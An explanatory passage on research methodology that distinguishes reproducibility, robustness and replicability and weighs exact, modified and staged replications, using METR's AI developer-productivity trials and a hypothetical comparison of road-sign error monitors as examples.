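"Replication" can refer to several different checks, and passing one is little evidence of passing another. The guidelines for AI trials distinguish repeating the same analysis on the same data (reproducibility), analysing the same data differently (robustness) and collecting new data on the same question (replicability). They cite a large social-science project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original but only 34% closely matched its numbers. In other work they cite, about half of published claims held up with new data.

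An exact replication collects new data but keeps the method as close to the original as possible. For the monitors, another team would draw new frames from the same routes and follow the same plan. If A's lead disappeared, the likely explanation would be chance or an undetected difference in procedure. Exact replication is the best check on conclusion validity, but it repeats any flaw in the measure, such as counting harmless errors as dangerous. It also takes nearly as many resources as the original study and may bring less credit.

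A replication with a planned change keeps most of the method and alters one feature, such as the classifier. A different result then suggests where the original finding stops applying. Researchers often change several things at once, as the DeepGini replication did with its code, data and competing methods. Agreement is then stronger evidence for the original claim, but if the results differ, it is difficult to tell which change was responsible.

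In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 246 programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Their organisation, METR, began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

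The tools had improved, but pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and most of the developers were new. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. They did this before the random assignment, so the comparison could still be fair for the tasks they submitted, but it wouldn't apply to the tasks they held back, which is a problem of external validity. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI. That damages internal validity because it makes the two sets of completed tasks different. METR believes the true speed-up is larger but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

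METR's proposed alternatives have drawbacks. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would prevent selection between tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power.

A third approach, favoured by several software-engineering reviewers, is to run a series of studies that moves from controlled to realistic settings. The road-sign group could first compare the monitors on recorded images, then in a simulator where a false alarm makes the car brake, and finally in a few vans with a safety driver. If A's lead disappeared in the simulator, the group could examine the effects of braking before taking any risk on a road. This is slow, though, and if the firm retrains its classifier between stages,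 the group is no longer testing the same system.

Testing in sequence can also lead the group to discard the better monitor early. B might do worse on recorded images but cause less unnecessary braking, and the group would never discover this if only the winner of each stage moved on. Keeping both monitors until the last stage requires more testing, but it lets the group see whether their ranking changes.
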